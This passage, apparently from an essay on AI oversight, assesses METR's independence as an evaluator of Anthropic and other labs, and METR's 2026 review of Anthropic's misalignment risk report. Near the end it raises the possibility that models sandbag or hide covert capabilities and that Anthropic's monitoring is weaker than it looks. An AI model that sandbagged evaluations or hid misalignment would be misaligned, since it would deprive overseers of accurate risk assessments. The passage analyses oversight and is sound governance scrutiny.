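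When a company has the right to approve a report, readers can be misled even if the company changes nothing, because they never learn about the reports it blocked. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a milder version of this problem. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company started the process and left.

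METR acknowledges that its relationships with these companies affected the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but if the report doesn't criticise a particular company, that is weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

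In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic still restricted METR's November assessment, allowing METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the key evidence. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

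Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

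METR says it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free computing from the companies. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally, but any outside evaluator needs access that only the company can grant. This hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. Gyges is still right about authority, because a voluntary arrangement gives METR no power to stop a release or demand documents.

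### METR's October 2026 review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment under the older, more restrictive arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

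Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, with less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

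Their agreement therefore depends heavily on capability evaluations. If weak elicitation or sandbagging had made the models look less capable than they were, the main reason for considering the risk low would be weaker. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

The review also shows that redactions can change what readers conclude. In 2025, METR found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. This time, examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
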